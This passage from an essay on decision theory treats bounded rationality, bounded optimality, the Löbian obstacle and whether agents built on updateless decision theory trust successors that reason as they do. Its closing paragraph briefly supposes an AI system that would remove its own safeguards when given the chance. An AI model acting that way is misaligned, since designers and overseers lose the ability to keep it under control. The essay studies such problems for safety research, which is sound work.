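The description is complete if it reaches a set *O* such that *O* = D(U(*O*)). Every way of settling her doubts about the options in *O* is then already in *O*.

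Lipman shows that the combined set of everything in D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on is not, in general, complete. One missing procedure begins with a computation about the reasoner's level-0 uncertainty, goes on to one about level 1, then one about level 2, and never stops. It belongs to no finite stage, because each stage contains only procedures that deal with the levels below it. But it is an option for someone who has all of those uncertainties.

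The problem remains even if we ban endless procedures. Suppose her first computation could return any whole number, and if it returns *n*, she performs a computation about level *n* and then acts. She always finishes after two computations, but the procedure as a whole contains instructions for every level, so no finite stage includes it either.

Lipman continues the construction past the finite stages. Stage ω combines all of them, and stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow, with another combined stage whenever the sequence has no last member. Set theorists call ω and the numbers after it transfinite ordinals. The construction must eventually stop adding procedures, because the ordinals continue without limit while the size of a procedure is bounded.

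For instance, suppose every computation outputs a finite string of letters and draws on no more levels than could be listed as first, second, third and so on. Then all the levels that a whole procedure draws on also fit in such a list. The construction failed at ω because the list 1, 2, 3, … eventually passes every stage before ω. But any such list of levels below ω₁, a much larger ordinal, stays below some stage before ω₁. So every procedure available at ω₁ had already appeared at an earlier stage, and the set is complete. If computations can have more outputs or draw on more levels, the same argument works with a larger ordinal.

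Computations have to be restricted in some way. If a single computation could draw on every level, however many there were, the set of procedures would always be larger than the set of possibilities they were about, and no stage would be complete. Lipman notes that the transfinite stages are unnecessary under tighter restrictions, if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and draws on finitely many levels, and the number of steps is limited. Each procedure then has a highest level, so it appears at the next finite stage. Any real computer or person satisfies these conditions.

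The theorem shows that an economist can assume, without inconsistency, that someone with limited abilities chooses the best procedure as she perceives it, as long as the model includes all of her options and all of her doubts about them. But the proof does not provide a way to find the right model, and it does not imply that the procedure she perceives as best is best. Lipman says that her perception "may be seriously flawed". In the invented table of A, B and C at the start, a user of C rates C highest and keeps using it, which fits Lipman's model even though C has the lowest true score.

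The fixed point here is also a set of options, not a procedure that recommends itself. Lipman says that no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even a reasoner with the complete set must choose while she still has some doubts.

### A firm that never finishes optimising

An earlier paper, *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988), studied what happens when an agent keeps recalculating the best rule to include the cost of the last calculation, and reached a less comfortable conclusion. Lipman discovered it after finishing his own paper, and said that its approach and conclusions were both quite different from his.

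Mongin later gave a simpler version about a firm that pays programmers to work out its best level of production. Suppose, for example, that the firm should hire eight workers if wages are low and five if wages are high. A rule that gives a different answer for each wage level costs $100 to program, and a rule that gives the same answer for both costs $40.

If the firm ignores the programmers' pay, its best rule is "eight if wages are low, five if they are high". Once it counts their pay, "always hire eight" is better when wages are low, because it leads to the same decision and saves $60. When wages are high, "always hire five" is better for the same reason. So the new recommendation is to use the first simple rule when wages are low and the second when they are high. But this recommendation also depends on wages, and someone has to be paid to work it out. Once the firm counts that cost,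 it should replace the recommendation with something simpler, and the same thing happens at the next level.

Mongin shows that if rules with more distinct answers always cost more, the sequence of recommended rules never converges unless the first rule gives the same answer at every wage. This exception applies only when the best decision never depends on the circumstances, in which case an agent has little need for a decision procedure.

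In this example, the firm hires eight workers at low wages whichever level it has reached, so only the rule changes. With other costs, the decision could change as well. Mongin warns that the result depends on the wage affecting the cost at every level, and he calls his case against optimisation an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

Mongin's result is consistent with Lipman's. Lipman puts all the options in one set, includes each procedure's cost in its value, and only then asks what the reasoner will choose. Mongin has the firm solve one level at a time. The calculation at each level leaves out its own cost, and there is always a further level that counts it.

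Mongin concludes that optimising can be irrational, because he thinks a principle of decision should be "reflectively coherent", meaning that it should lead to the same conclusion whether we apply it only to the circumstances or also to the way we applied it. This requirement is close to self-endorsement and has the same weakness. Mongin's example of a principle that can pass where optimisation fails is a routine that optimises up to some level and, at every higher level, keeps the rule from the level below. The routine is stable only because it contains an instruction not to reconsider, like the program that chose its successor by copying itself. Mongin admits that such routines might be grossly inefficient.

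### Judging a program from outside

Lipman and Mongin ask what the reasoner would choose at each level. Computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead compare the results of whole programs. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they proposed this approach as a foundation for artificial intelligence, whose theorists had mostly studied perfect reasoners.

Their definition has four ingredients:

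- a machine *M*, which can run only certain programs
- a collection **E** of environments the machine might face
- a probability p(*E*) for each environment *E* in the collection
- a utility function U, which scores everything that happens in an environment

The value of a program *l* is its average score:

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = the sum, over all environments *E*, of p(*E*) × U(what happens in *E* when *M* runs *l*)

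A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value. The utility function and the probabilities are the designer's, and the program doesn't have to represent them or make estimates of its own.

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three older standards, using chess as an example. A perfectly rational player would always make the move with the highest expected value instantly, which no computer can do. A "calculatively rational" program eventually finds the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long. A "metalevel rational" program thinks about each move as well as the available time allows, but choosing the best way to think may be harder than choosing the move. Bounded optimality is different because some program always achieves it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (a number with about 20 million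 digits), so at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament conditions.

Herbert Simon had already called for something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s while arguing that economists should replace their perfectly rational agent with one that has the information and computing power of a real organism. Simon mostly studied satisficing, and Russell and Subramanian thought he had not developed a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

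Their definition ends the regress by counting all the time a program uses equally, including time spent choosing how to think. The comparison between programs takes place outside the machine and uses none of its time, so the program has no higher-level choice left to make.

### When comparing costs more than it gains

Suppose that every step of computation costs 1 unit and that a machine can run any of three programs. The first looks up an approximate answer in a table. The second calculates a more accurate answer. The third takes three steps to compare the first two methods, correctly determines that the lookup is the better method, and then looks up the answer.

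| Program | Gain from the answer | Steps | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Calculate | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Compare, then look up | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The program that looks up the answer does best. It never examines itself, so like the rule of buying an index fund, it neither endorses nor undermines itself. The comparing program does worst, although its comparison is correct. If it included itself in the comparison, it would find that both of the others do better. An accurate program of this kind must undermine itself, because the time it spends finding the best method keeps it from being the best program.

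Russell and Subramanian prove a general version of this for machines that run a fixed series of procedures and use the best answer they get. If answers lose value at a constant rate as time passes, the best program is always a single procedure, the one whose quality minus the value lost while it runs is highest.

Comparing methods can still be worthwhile. Suppose a reasoner currently calculates and has *N* tasks ahead of her. If she keeps calculating, she will gain 4*N* units. If she compares the methods once and looks up the answers from then on, she will gain 6*N* − 3, which is more if *N* is at least 2. A reasoner who already looks up the answers would gain nothing from the comparison and lose three units. But neither reasoner knows which position she is in until she has compared the methods.

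The best program can also include a check if tasks differ and the check takes little computation. Suppose the table works for only some tasks and gains nothing on the rest, while calculating still gains 10 on all of them. A three-step check for whether the table will work is never worthwhile, because even if the table always worked, checking and looking up would net 3, while always calculating nets 4. But if the check subtracted only half a unit and the table worked for half the tasks, checking first would net 4.5 on average, compared with 4 for always calculating and 2.5 for always looking up. So whether the best program monitors its own methods depends on the tasks and on how much computation the monitoring takes.

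Unpredictable deadlines give another reason to use several methods. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. An existing machine used a single neural network. Their simulated machine ran a quick, rough network first, then slower, more accurate ones, and used the best answer available when the next letter arrived. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, this sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, with no additional computing power. The designers worked out the sequence beforehand, so the machine did not have to calculate how long to spend on each letter.

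### Allowing for a faster machine

Finding the best program is feasible for a mail sorter with a few networks to choose from, but Russell and Subramanian expected it to be very difficult for more complicated agents. They therefore also defined a weaker property called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if there is some constant *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. In the worst-case version, a program's score at each level of complexity is its lowest score in any environment of that complexity, and the same *k* must work at every level above some threshold. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they call a sorting algorithm efficient.

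The weaker standard allows one program to handle many kinds of time pressure. Suppose a machine has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, the machine's best possible average quality is 0.25, which it can achieve, for instance, by running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. A "universal" program runs whatever would be best for a deadline of one second, then two, then four, then eight, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds and averages about 0.55. Russell and Subramanian prove that for deadlines like these, a program built this way does at least as well as the best specialised program if its machine is faster by a constant factor. If an answer instead loses value steadily as time passes, someone has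 to tell the program how good an answer must be before it stops.

The allowance is generous for judging an actual reasoner. In the lookup example, calculating would match the best program if it ran on a machine 1.5 times as fast, because it would gain 10 and lose 4. The comparing program would match it on a machine four times as fast. All three programs therefore pass the average-case version of the test, although one nets twice as much as another on the actual machine. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passed, unless *k* were enormous, but a reasoner who can't buy a faster machine has reason to care about *k* even when it is small.

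### Rational procedures that lead to irrational actions

The reasoner who looks up her answer gets 7 when she could have had 10. She seems to have used the right method but done the wrong thing. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls this the problem of rational irrationality and tries to solve it together with the regress.

Thorstad's main example is a satisficer booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first one that qualifies. This method is quick and sensible, but it makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, the rational thing to do is to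 be irrational, a conclusion Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid.

One way to avoid it is to call an action rational whenever it results from an appropriate way of deciding. Simon took this view, which Thorstad calls orthodox among theorists of bounded rationality. Thorstad objects that it counts too many actions as rational. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may be managing their attention well, since double-checking every quick answer would take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth. If so, their answer would be rational on Simon's view, and so would a bet on it.

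Another way is to lower the standard and call an action rational if it is good enough. Thorstad finds this unconvincing too. It would allow someone selling her house to turn down a higher price that involved no delay or risk, just because the lower one was satisfactory. It also doesn't stop the regress, because she still has to decide what counts as good enough, and she can deliberate about that.

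Thorstad's own solution is to judge the booking and the way of choosing it separately, both by the strict standard of doing what is best. Booking the room was irrational if another available room had higher expected utility. Satisficing was rational if no other way of choosing had higher expected utility, after counting the time and effort of thinking. Neither judgment affects the other, and Knight's paradox disappears because they are about different things.

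The regress becomes a series of separate questions about how to act, how to decide how to act, and so on. A person faces only the questions where she has real options, which may be the first two or three. Even if she could deliberate at the twelfth order, it would probably be rational not to. Thorstad therefore sees no need for a model that combines all the levels, and he doubts that Lipman's transfinite model has much to do with the problems people face. Lipman could reply that he never supposed people thought about the model.

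This seems a sensible way to describe the hotel guest and the investor who bought an index fund instead of calculating, but it does not fully answer Savage. If the bettor guesses that the digit of π is 3 and it is 7, her way of choosing was rational, but whether her bet was rational depends on which probabilities we use. By the ordinary theory, the bet was irrational because what she knew about π implied that it would lose. If we instead use the probability of 1/10 that she gave each digit, the bet was fine, but then we need an account of which probabilities a limited reasoner ought to have. The same question arises for procedures, since their expected utilities also depend on facts that she may be unable to work out.

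### Who chooses the environments?

Bounded optimality doesn't depend on the reasoner's own probabilities, but it does depend on the designer's. In the example where the table works for only some tasks, always looking up beats always calculating if the table works for more than five tasks in seven, and does worse if it works for fewer. So a program can be bounded-optimal given one designer's probabilities but not another's, even if the designers agree about how both programs work.

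Savage's bet is an extreme case. Suppose ten programs each print a different digit without calculating anything. One of them prints the right digit and wins the $10 in a single step, so if this bet is the only task, that program is bounded-optimal. Including many environments and being unsure which is real doesn't avoid this, because the digit of π is the same in all of them. The designer has to include bets on more digits than the machine can store. Only then will the best program need a method for finding digits, or a policy of guessing when finding them takes too much computation. Bounded optimality is a useful standard only if the environments vary enough to prevent a program from succeeding by luck.

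For a mail sorter, the environments are easy to choose, because the designer can measure how often letters arrive. The choice is harder for a person, who has no designer. We could use the situations she will actually face, but nobody knows what they are, and if there are only a few, the best program will again be one that happens to contain the answers. We could use the situations in which humans evolved, but a program that did well in those might be bad at choosing a pension. Psychologists face this choice when they try to explain human thinking as a good use of limited resources, as in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). If they can pick the environment after seeing how people behave, they can make many habits look optimal.

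An alternative is to require good performance in every environment, so that nobody has to choose. This is too much to ask, even of agents with unlimited computing power. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study whether an agent that learns as it goes can do as well as possible in the long run ("asymptotically"), whatever the environment. They prove that no agent can meet the strong version of this requirement. For some ways of weighing future rewards against present ones, an agent can meet a weaker version, but the agent they construct is non-computable, so no computer could run it. A bounded reasoner therefore has to give up some environments to do well in others. Regret bounds are a weaker requirement, since they only compare a learner with the best procedure on a fixed list.

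### How would the reasoner know?

Even if everyone agreed on the environments, a bounded-optimal program might be unable to verify that it is bounded-optimal. This doesn't make the program perform any worse, but it matters to someone who has to choose or improve a program and wants to know when to stop. Checking every program that fits in 8 megabytes is infeasible. The definition guarantees that a best program exists, much as Lipman's theorem guarantees that a complete set of options exists, but neither provides a way to find what it guarantees.

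Russell and Subramanian take a step towards finding the bounded-optimal program by learning from examples. Their designer trains a rule for each possible running time and estimates how good each rule is. If every rule is within ε of the best one for its running time, and every estimate is within δ of the truth, her assembled program is within ε + 2δ of the bounded-optimal one. The δ counts twice because she might overrate the program she picks and underrate the one she should have picked. With rules within 0.02 of the best and estimates within 0.01 of the truth, she loses at most 0.04. She can make large estimation errors unlikely by collecting enough examples.

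The result assumes that future tasks will resemble the examples. It also leaves out the cost of the learning, which takes place before the program starts work. This is reasonable for a mail sorter that will handle millions of letters. A person has to learn while she works, with the same brain and in the same hours. Russell and Subramanian recognise that an agent that learns for itself may have no stable best program if its memory is too small. It would have to adapt to what lies just ahead and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. (A Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is worthwhile.)

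The designer has limited time too. She must decide how many programs to try and how many examples to collect, and those decisions lead to the same regress as the reasoner's did. We could also judge her from outside, by comparing her programs with those of other designers who had the same resources. This would evaluate her methods without adding another level to the regress, but the result would come too late to help her decide when to stop searching.

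## When can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A designer who cannot test every program could let one program choose the next. That program will rarely be able to predict everything its successor will do. A club player who asks a grandmaster to finish her game is in a similar position. She can't predict his moves, or she could play as well as he does, but she has good reason to expect them to be better than hers. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this observation a requirement, which they called the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025), a theory of trust has to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's choices. The agent's trust must therefore rest on general facts about how the successor chooses.

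If an agent trusts its own reasoning, it seems that it should also trust a successor that reasons in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that this inference fails for agents that act only on proofs.

### Acting only on proofs

Their agent uses a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, such as those of ordinary set theory. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. To approve the successor, it would need to prove three statements in T:

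1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So the successor will take only safe actions.

The agent can prove the first statement by reading the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second is the problem. We would accept it because we believe T's theorems are true, but the agent has to prove it in T.

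Martin Löb showed in 1955 why an agent that reasons in a formal system T can't prove in T, for every action, "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ, even if φ is false. Suppose pressing a red button sets off an explosion, and let φ be "pressing the red button is safe". If T proved the statement about every action, it would prove "if T proves that pressing the red button is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that pressing the button is safe. The same goes for every other action, so the agent would approve anything.

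The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L, "if T proves L, then φ", which refers to its own provability. The proof also assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L means. Proofs in T are easy to check, so T also proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of φ.
2. So if T proves L, then T proves φ. By the assumption, φ then follows. Hence if T proves L, then φ.
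3. The last sentence of step 2 is L itself, and all of this reasoning can take place within T. So T proves L.
4. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and with step 2 this gives a proof of φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". The statement "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to T being consistent, and a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

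### Trusting only weaker successors

The agent can get around the theorem if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't approve another this way. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, find this unsatisfactory because an agent that improves itself should not have to give up part of its mathematics at every step.

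One proposed agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that tries to suggest better ones. The agent doesn't trust this component, so it follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof, in a formal theory T, that the suggestion is at least as good as the fallback. Otherwise it uses the fallback. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse, in expected utility, than its fallback. But the agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor built the same way, because the argument relies on T's theorems being true.

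An agent with an extra axiom saying that it can trust successors with the same theory can end up putting off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice tomorrow with the same code. It reasons that if it does nothing today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The axiom lets it trust that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and does nothing. Each version of the agent approves the next one for this reason, and the approval would be correct if any later version pressed the button, but they all reason the same way and none of them does.

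An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete this argument, because it can't assume that tomorrow's proof will be right, so it presses the button today. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. It prevents safe rewrites, but it also keeps the agent from mistakenly putting off pressing the button. A good solution has to allow safe rewrites without allowing that delay.

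A more promising repair uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. Because the sequence is infinite, the agent can rewrite itself any number of times. Each statement in the class says that some condition holds at every time, where a computer could check the condition for any particular time, as in "There is no explosion by time *t*, for every *t*." The class excludes "Someone will press the button eventually," because no amount of waiting could refute it. To compare actions, Fallenstein and Soares give less weight to later rewards, so that the total stays finite and the comparison has the required form.

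### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) tries another repair on a simpler problem. A program will be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The programmer wants every program in the chain to accept the chocolate.

A program is good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good. A program with this design can't accept a copy of itself, because it would first have to prove that any successor it can prove to be good really is good. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that a program that refuses chocolate is good.

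Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this new sense. A copy of the program easily meets the new definition, because it accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is good in the new sense. The program doesn't have to show in advance that those proofs will be correct.

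A reader suspected that many properties would fit this circular definition, so programs using different ones would not trust each other. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such properties are provably equivalent. Payor calls the solution brittle and says someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The program also rejects some successors that seem harmless, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists.

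The argument showing that the copy passes applies to any theory T, even a false one. Suppose we added an axiom to T saying that a chocolate-refusing program is good in the new sense. The original program would then accept both its own copy and the chocolate-refusing program. We can conclude that every program in the chain will take the chocolate only if we believe that what T proves is true, and the program's acceptance of its copy gives us no reason to believe that.

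### Trust without proof

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept a successor with a 1% chance of failure if every alternative has a lower expected utility, so it doesn't need a proof that its successor will never go wrong. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that such agents might find it easier to trust their successors. But Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, that still runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

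Armstrong did not prove that any such agent would preserve itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones and so do not want to change those properties.

Their theorems are about updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Its standard example is a problem from Vladimir Nesov. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid him on heads. Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

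- paying on heads: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- refusing: $0

Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $10 and gains you nothing. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory take the result into account and refuse. Before the toss, they would have paid up to $45 for a way to bind themselves to pay, so they don't trust their later selves with this choice. An updateless agent still uses the probabilities it had before the toss, so it pays.

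Dai's improved version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. A policy lists an action for every observation the agent might make, and the rule is:

chosen policy = the policy π with the highest E(utility | I follow π)

E is an expected value under the agent's prior. The agent's observations determine which part of the policy it follows, but they never change the probabilities it used to choose the policy.

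### The theorem for whole policies

Demski and colleagues suppose that for every action by which an agent rewrites itself, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. A robot could modify its circuits with a soldering iron, for example, or only pretend to. Every policy that includes rewrites then has an "effective" version, which behaves identically but contains no rewrites. If the original policy has the robot rewire itself on Monday so that it will turn left on Tuesday, the effective version has it pretend to rewire itself on Monday and choose to turn left on Tuesday.

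The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes a rewrite.
2. Its effective version behaves in the same way, so by policy fairness it has the same expected utility.
3. The effective version contains no rewrites. So no policy with a rewrite is better than every policy without one.

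UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some fairness assumption like this is necessary, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for not rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues think it would be unfair, for example, to punish an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python, but fair to punish it for walking east, since it could have walked another way.

The theorem doesn't rule out indifference between keeping UDT 1.1 and replacing it. The agent could replace itself with a table that lists the action its policy prescribes for each observation. The table would behave the same way, so by policy fairness the agent would be indifferent. The theorem therefore shows that UDT 1.1 is reflectively consistent but not that it is reflectively stable, because the agent may also approve a successor that doesn't use UDT to make decisions.

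Policy fairness is also a strong assumption for a bounded reasoner. In the earlier lookup example, the program that compared methods before answering gave the same answer as the direct lookup but took longer, so a reasoner running it would have had reason to rewrite itself. In Demski and colleagues' model, a policy maps observations directly to actions, so thinking takes no time and an agent never has this reason to rewrite itself.

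Another reason they are dissatisfied with the theorem is that it violates the Vingean principle. UDT 1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust any later reasoning. No realistic agent could do this, because even with only 100 possible observations and two actions for each, there are 2^100 policies to compare, or about 10^30.

### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, needs less calculation. When the agent observes something, it looks for the best action in response to that observation, still using its prior to judge actions, and makes its other choices separately. But it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on each of two occasions. It knows which occasion it is on, but someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green twice, $5 if it presses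 red twice, and nothing otherwise.

If an agent's prior assigns probability *g* to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10*g* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*). Red is better if *g* is below one third. An agent that starts with such a low *g* on both occasions will press red twice and get $5, when pressing green twice would have earned $10. If, on the first occasion, it could press green and also rewrite itself to press green on the second, it would do so. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile in this problem.

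To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues assume policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent will follow, the agent judges each action in that policy, on its own, to be at least as good as the action it will actually take. The button agent fails this condition because it rates pressing green twice above pressing red twice, but rates each single green press below a red one.

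UDT 1.0 also never strictly prefers a rewrite if policy fairness and policy coordination hold. Suppose it did, after some observation. The effective version of its policy would be just as good overall, so by policy coordination the agent would have to judge the pretended rewrite at least as good as the real one, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues criticise their own proof for assuming too much. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and its decision procedure does little to justify that trust.

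Their third theorem gives the agent more of the work. The agent doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by UDT 1.0, and each rewrite can fix only one other choice. The argument compares forcing a later choice with leaving it open:

1. Forcing a later choice is worth the same as pretending to force it and then making that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices the agent could make, one now and one later.
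3. The agent expects at least as much if it leaves the later choice to a calculation of the best pair.
4. Its later self will consider only its own choice, but the agent is certain that this will lead to the same action.
5. It already knows that its later self will choose in this way, so it expects no gain from the rewrite.

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 each rely on an assumption. Demski and colleagues are most concerned about the one in step 3, "Faith in Joint Argmax". Suppose the best pair of choices has an expected utility of 9 by the agent's own probabilities, but the agent hasn't yet done the calculation that would identify that pair. The assumption requires the agent to expect at least 9 from whatever the calculation will pick. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean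 principle.

The assumption also favours overconfidence. An agent that expects 20 satisfies it, but one that expects only 8.5 because it allows for mistakes in its calculations does not. We therefore can't tell just from an agent satisfying the assumption whether its opinion of its own abilities is realistic or greatly inflated.

### An agent with the wrong prior

Every expected value in these theorems comes from the agent's prior, which represents its beliefs. The proof for UDT 1.1 does not assume that those beliefs are accurate. Policy fairness is also a condition on the agent's beliefs, so an agent satisfies it by believing that only its behaviour matters, whether or not that is true.

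In the valley described earlier, the weather stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time. Suppose an updateless agent starts out certain that each day has a 90% chance of differing from the day before, regardless of what has happened so far. Over 1,000 daily forecasts, it expects to be right 900 times if it always predicts a change and 100 times if it always predicts no change. The true figures are the reverse. The agent will predict a change every day, and by the theorem it will never prefer to rewrite itself, because it judges every rewrite by the same prior.

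The updateless agent makes the same forecasts as the crude reverse inductor, but its errors last longer. Over 1,000 days, the reverse inductor preferred an inductive successor by her own estimates, whereas the updateless agent has a coherent prior and expects to gain nothing by handing over to one.

Updateless agents can learn from experience if their priors allow it. An agent whose prior left open how often the weather changes would choose a policy such as "predict change or no change, whichever has been more common so far". It would soon predict that the weather will stay the same, and be right about 90% of the time. Both agents tile, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

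In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) acknowledges that updateless decision theory has to get its prior from somewhere, which he considers a real drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid it because they need only the agent's current beliefs. He adds that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that their probabilities will come to match the facts.

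Finding a good prior is even harder for a bounded reasoner, who is uncertain about mathematics as well as empirical facts. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. A logical inductor revises these probabilities so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit it without limit. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. An agent that chooses what it would have committed to at the start may therefore be relying on nonsensical probabilities.

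They would like such an agent to rely on its later, better beliefs when that helps, and they illustrate this with a variant of the $10 problem. The predictor now uses a coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets you watch some practice tosses first. Suppose that on tails he considers only what you would have done after seeing those same tosses. If the probability of heads is *h*, paying is worthwhile when 100(1 − *h*) is greater than 10*h*, or *h* is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, Laplace's rule of succession gives *h* = 11/12, so an updateless agent will refuse to pay, because its original policy was to learn from the tosses.

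Suppose instead that on tails he averages over everything you might have done after any series of practice tosses. If you would pay after a given series, that adds $50 times the series' probability to your expected winnings and costs at most $10 times its probability. An updateless agent will therefore pay no matter which tosses it sees. In both versions the agent does as well as its prior allows. Demski and colleagues did not yet know how to get the same behaviour from a logical inductor, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

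### Replacing perfect self-knowledge with learning

An unsigned paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to relax the third theorem. It is undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025 and was online by June 2026. Its first result is that if an agent expects its own calculation to fall short of the best pair of choices by some amount, it may prefer a rewrite by no more than that amount. For example, if the best pair is worth 9 and the agent expects 8.5 from its own calculation, it may prefer a rewrite by at most 0.5.

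The shortfall can disappear with experience. The agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, using the learner from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which follows recommendations that yield the predicted rewards. The paper proves that, under further conditions, the agent's average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero.

An average can tend to zero while large errors continue. Suppose the agent prefers a rewrite by a full unit in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has no such preference in other rounds. After 1,024 rounds this has happened 11 times, so the average is about 0.01. But if the agent permanently changes itself in one of those 11 rounds, its good behaviour in the others will not undo the change.

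The further conditions concern coordination between choices. In the simplest version, the agent's choice on one occasion must give it no information about its choice on another, and it must have an action that is best whatever it does on the other occasion. The agent can drop the first condition if it considers only situations where the action it takes is the best response to anything it might do elsewhere. It can check this itself, but it may then get a worse outcome than it could have had.

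Another way is to explore by trying every combination of choices infinitely often, but in a steadily shrinking share of rounds. If each combination keeps the same average reward over time, the agent's own average reward approaches the best possible, and its average preference for rewriting itself again tends to zero. The agent can learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth without testing it, by making both of the choices that the rewrite would have produced. But this method doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

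Exploration caused difficulties in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at a theorem for expected-utility maximisers. One step of the argument requires the agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility, and an exploring agent sometimes takes another. The newer paper avoids this difficulty because it concerns averages, which rare exploration barely changes.

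Unlike the mistaken weather forecaster, the exploring agent tries both forecasts and sees how often each is right, so it would discover that its original beliefs were wrong. It ends up with little wish to change itself because it is doing nearly as well as possible. The rewards are the evidence that its procedure is good, and its self-trust is a by-product of doing well.

### Why anyone would want an agent that tiles

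Demski and colleagues' first reason for wanting tiling is to preserve properties that someone already has grounds to value. They do not present it as proof that an agent's beliefs or goals are good. If an AI system would remove one of its safeguards when given the chance, its designers have to make sure that it never gets one. A theorem showing that the safeguard tiles would remove this worry, at least as far as its assumptions hold. If the same theorem applied to a system with a harmful goal, that goal would persist too.

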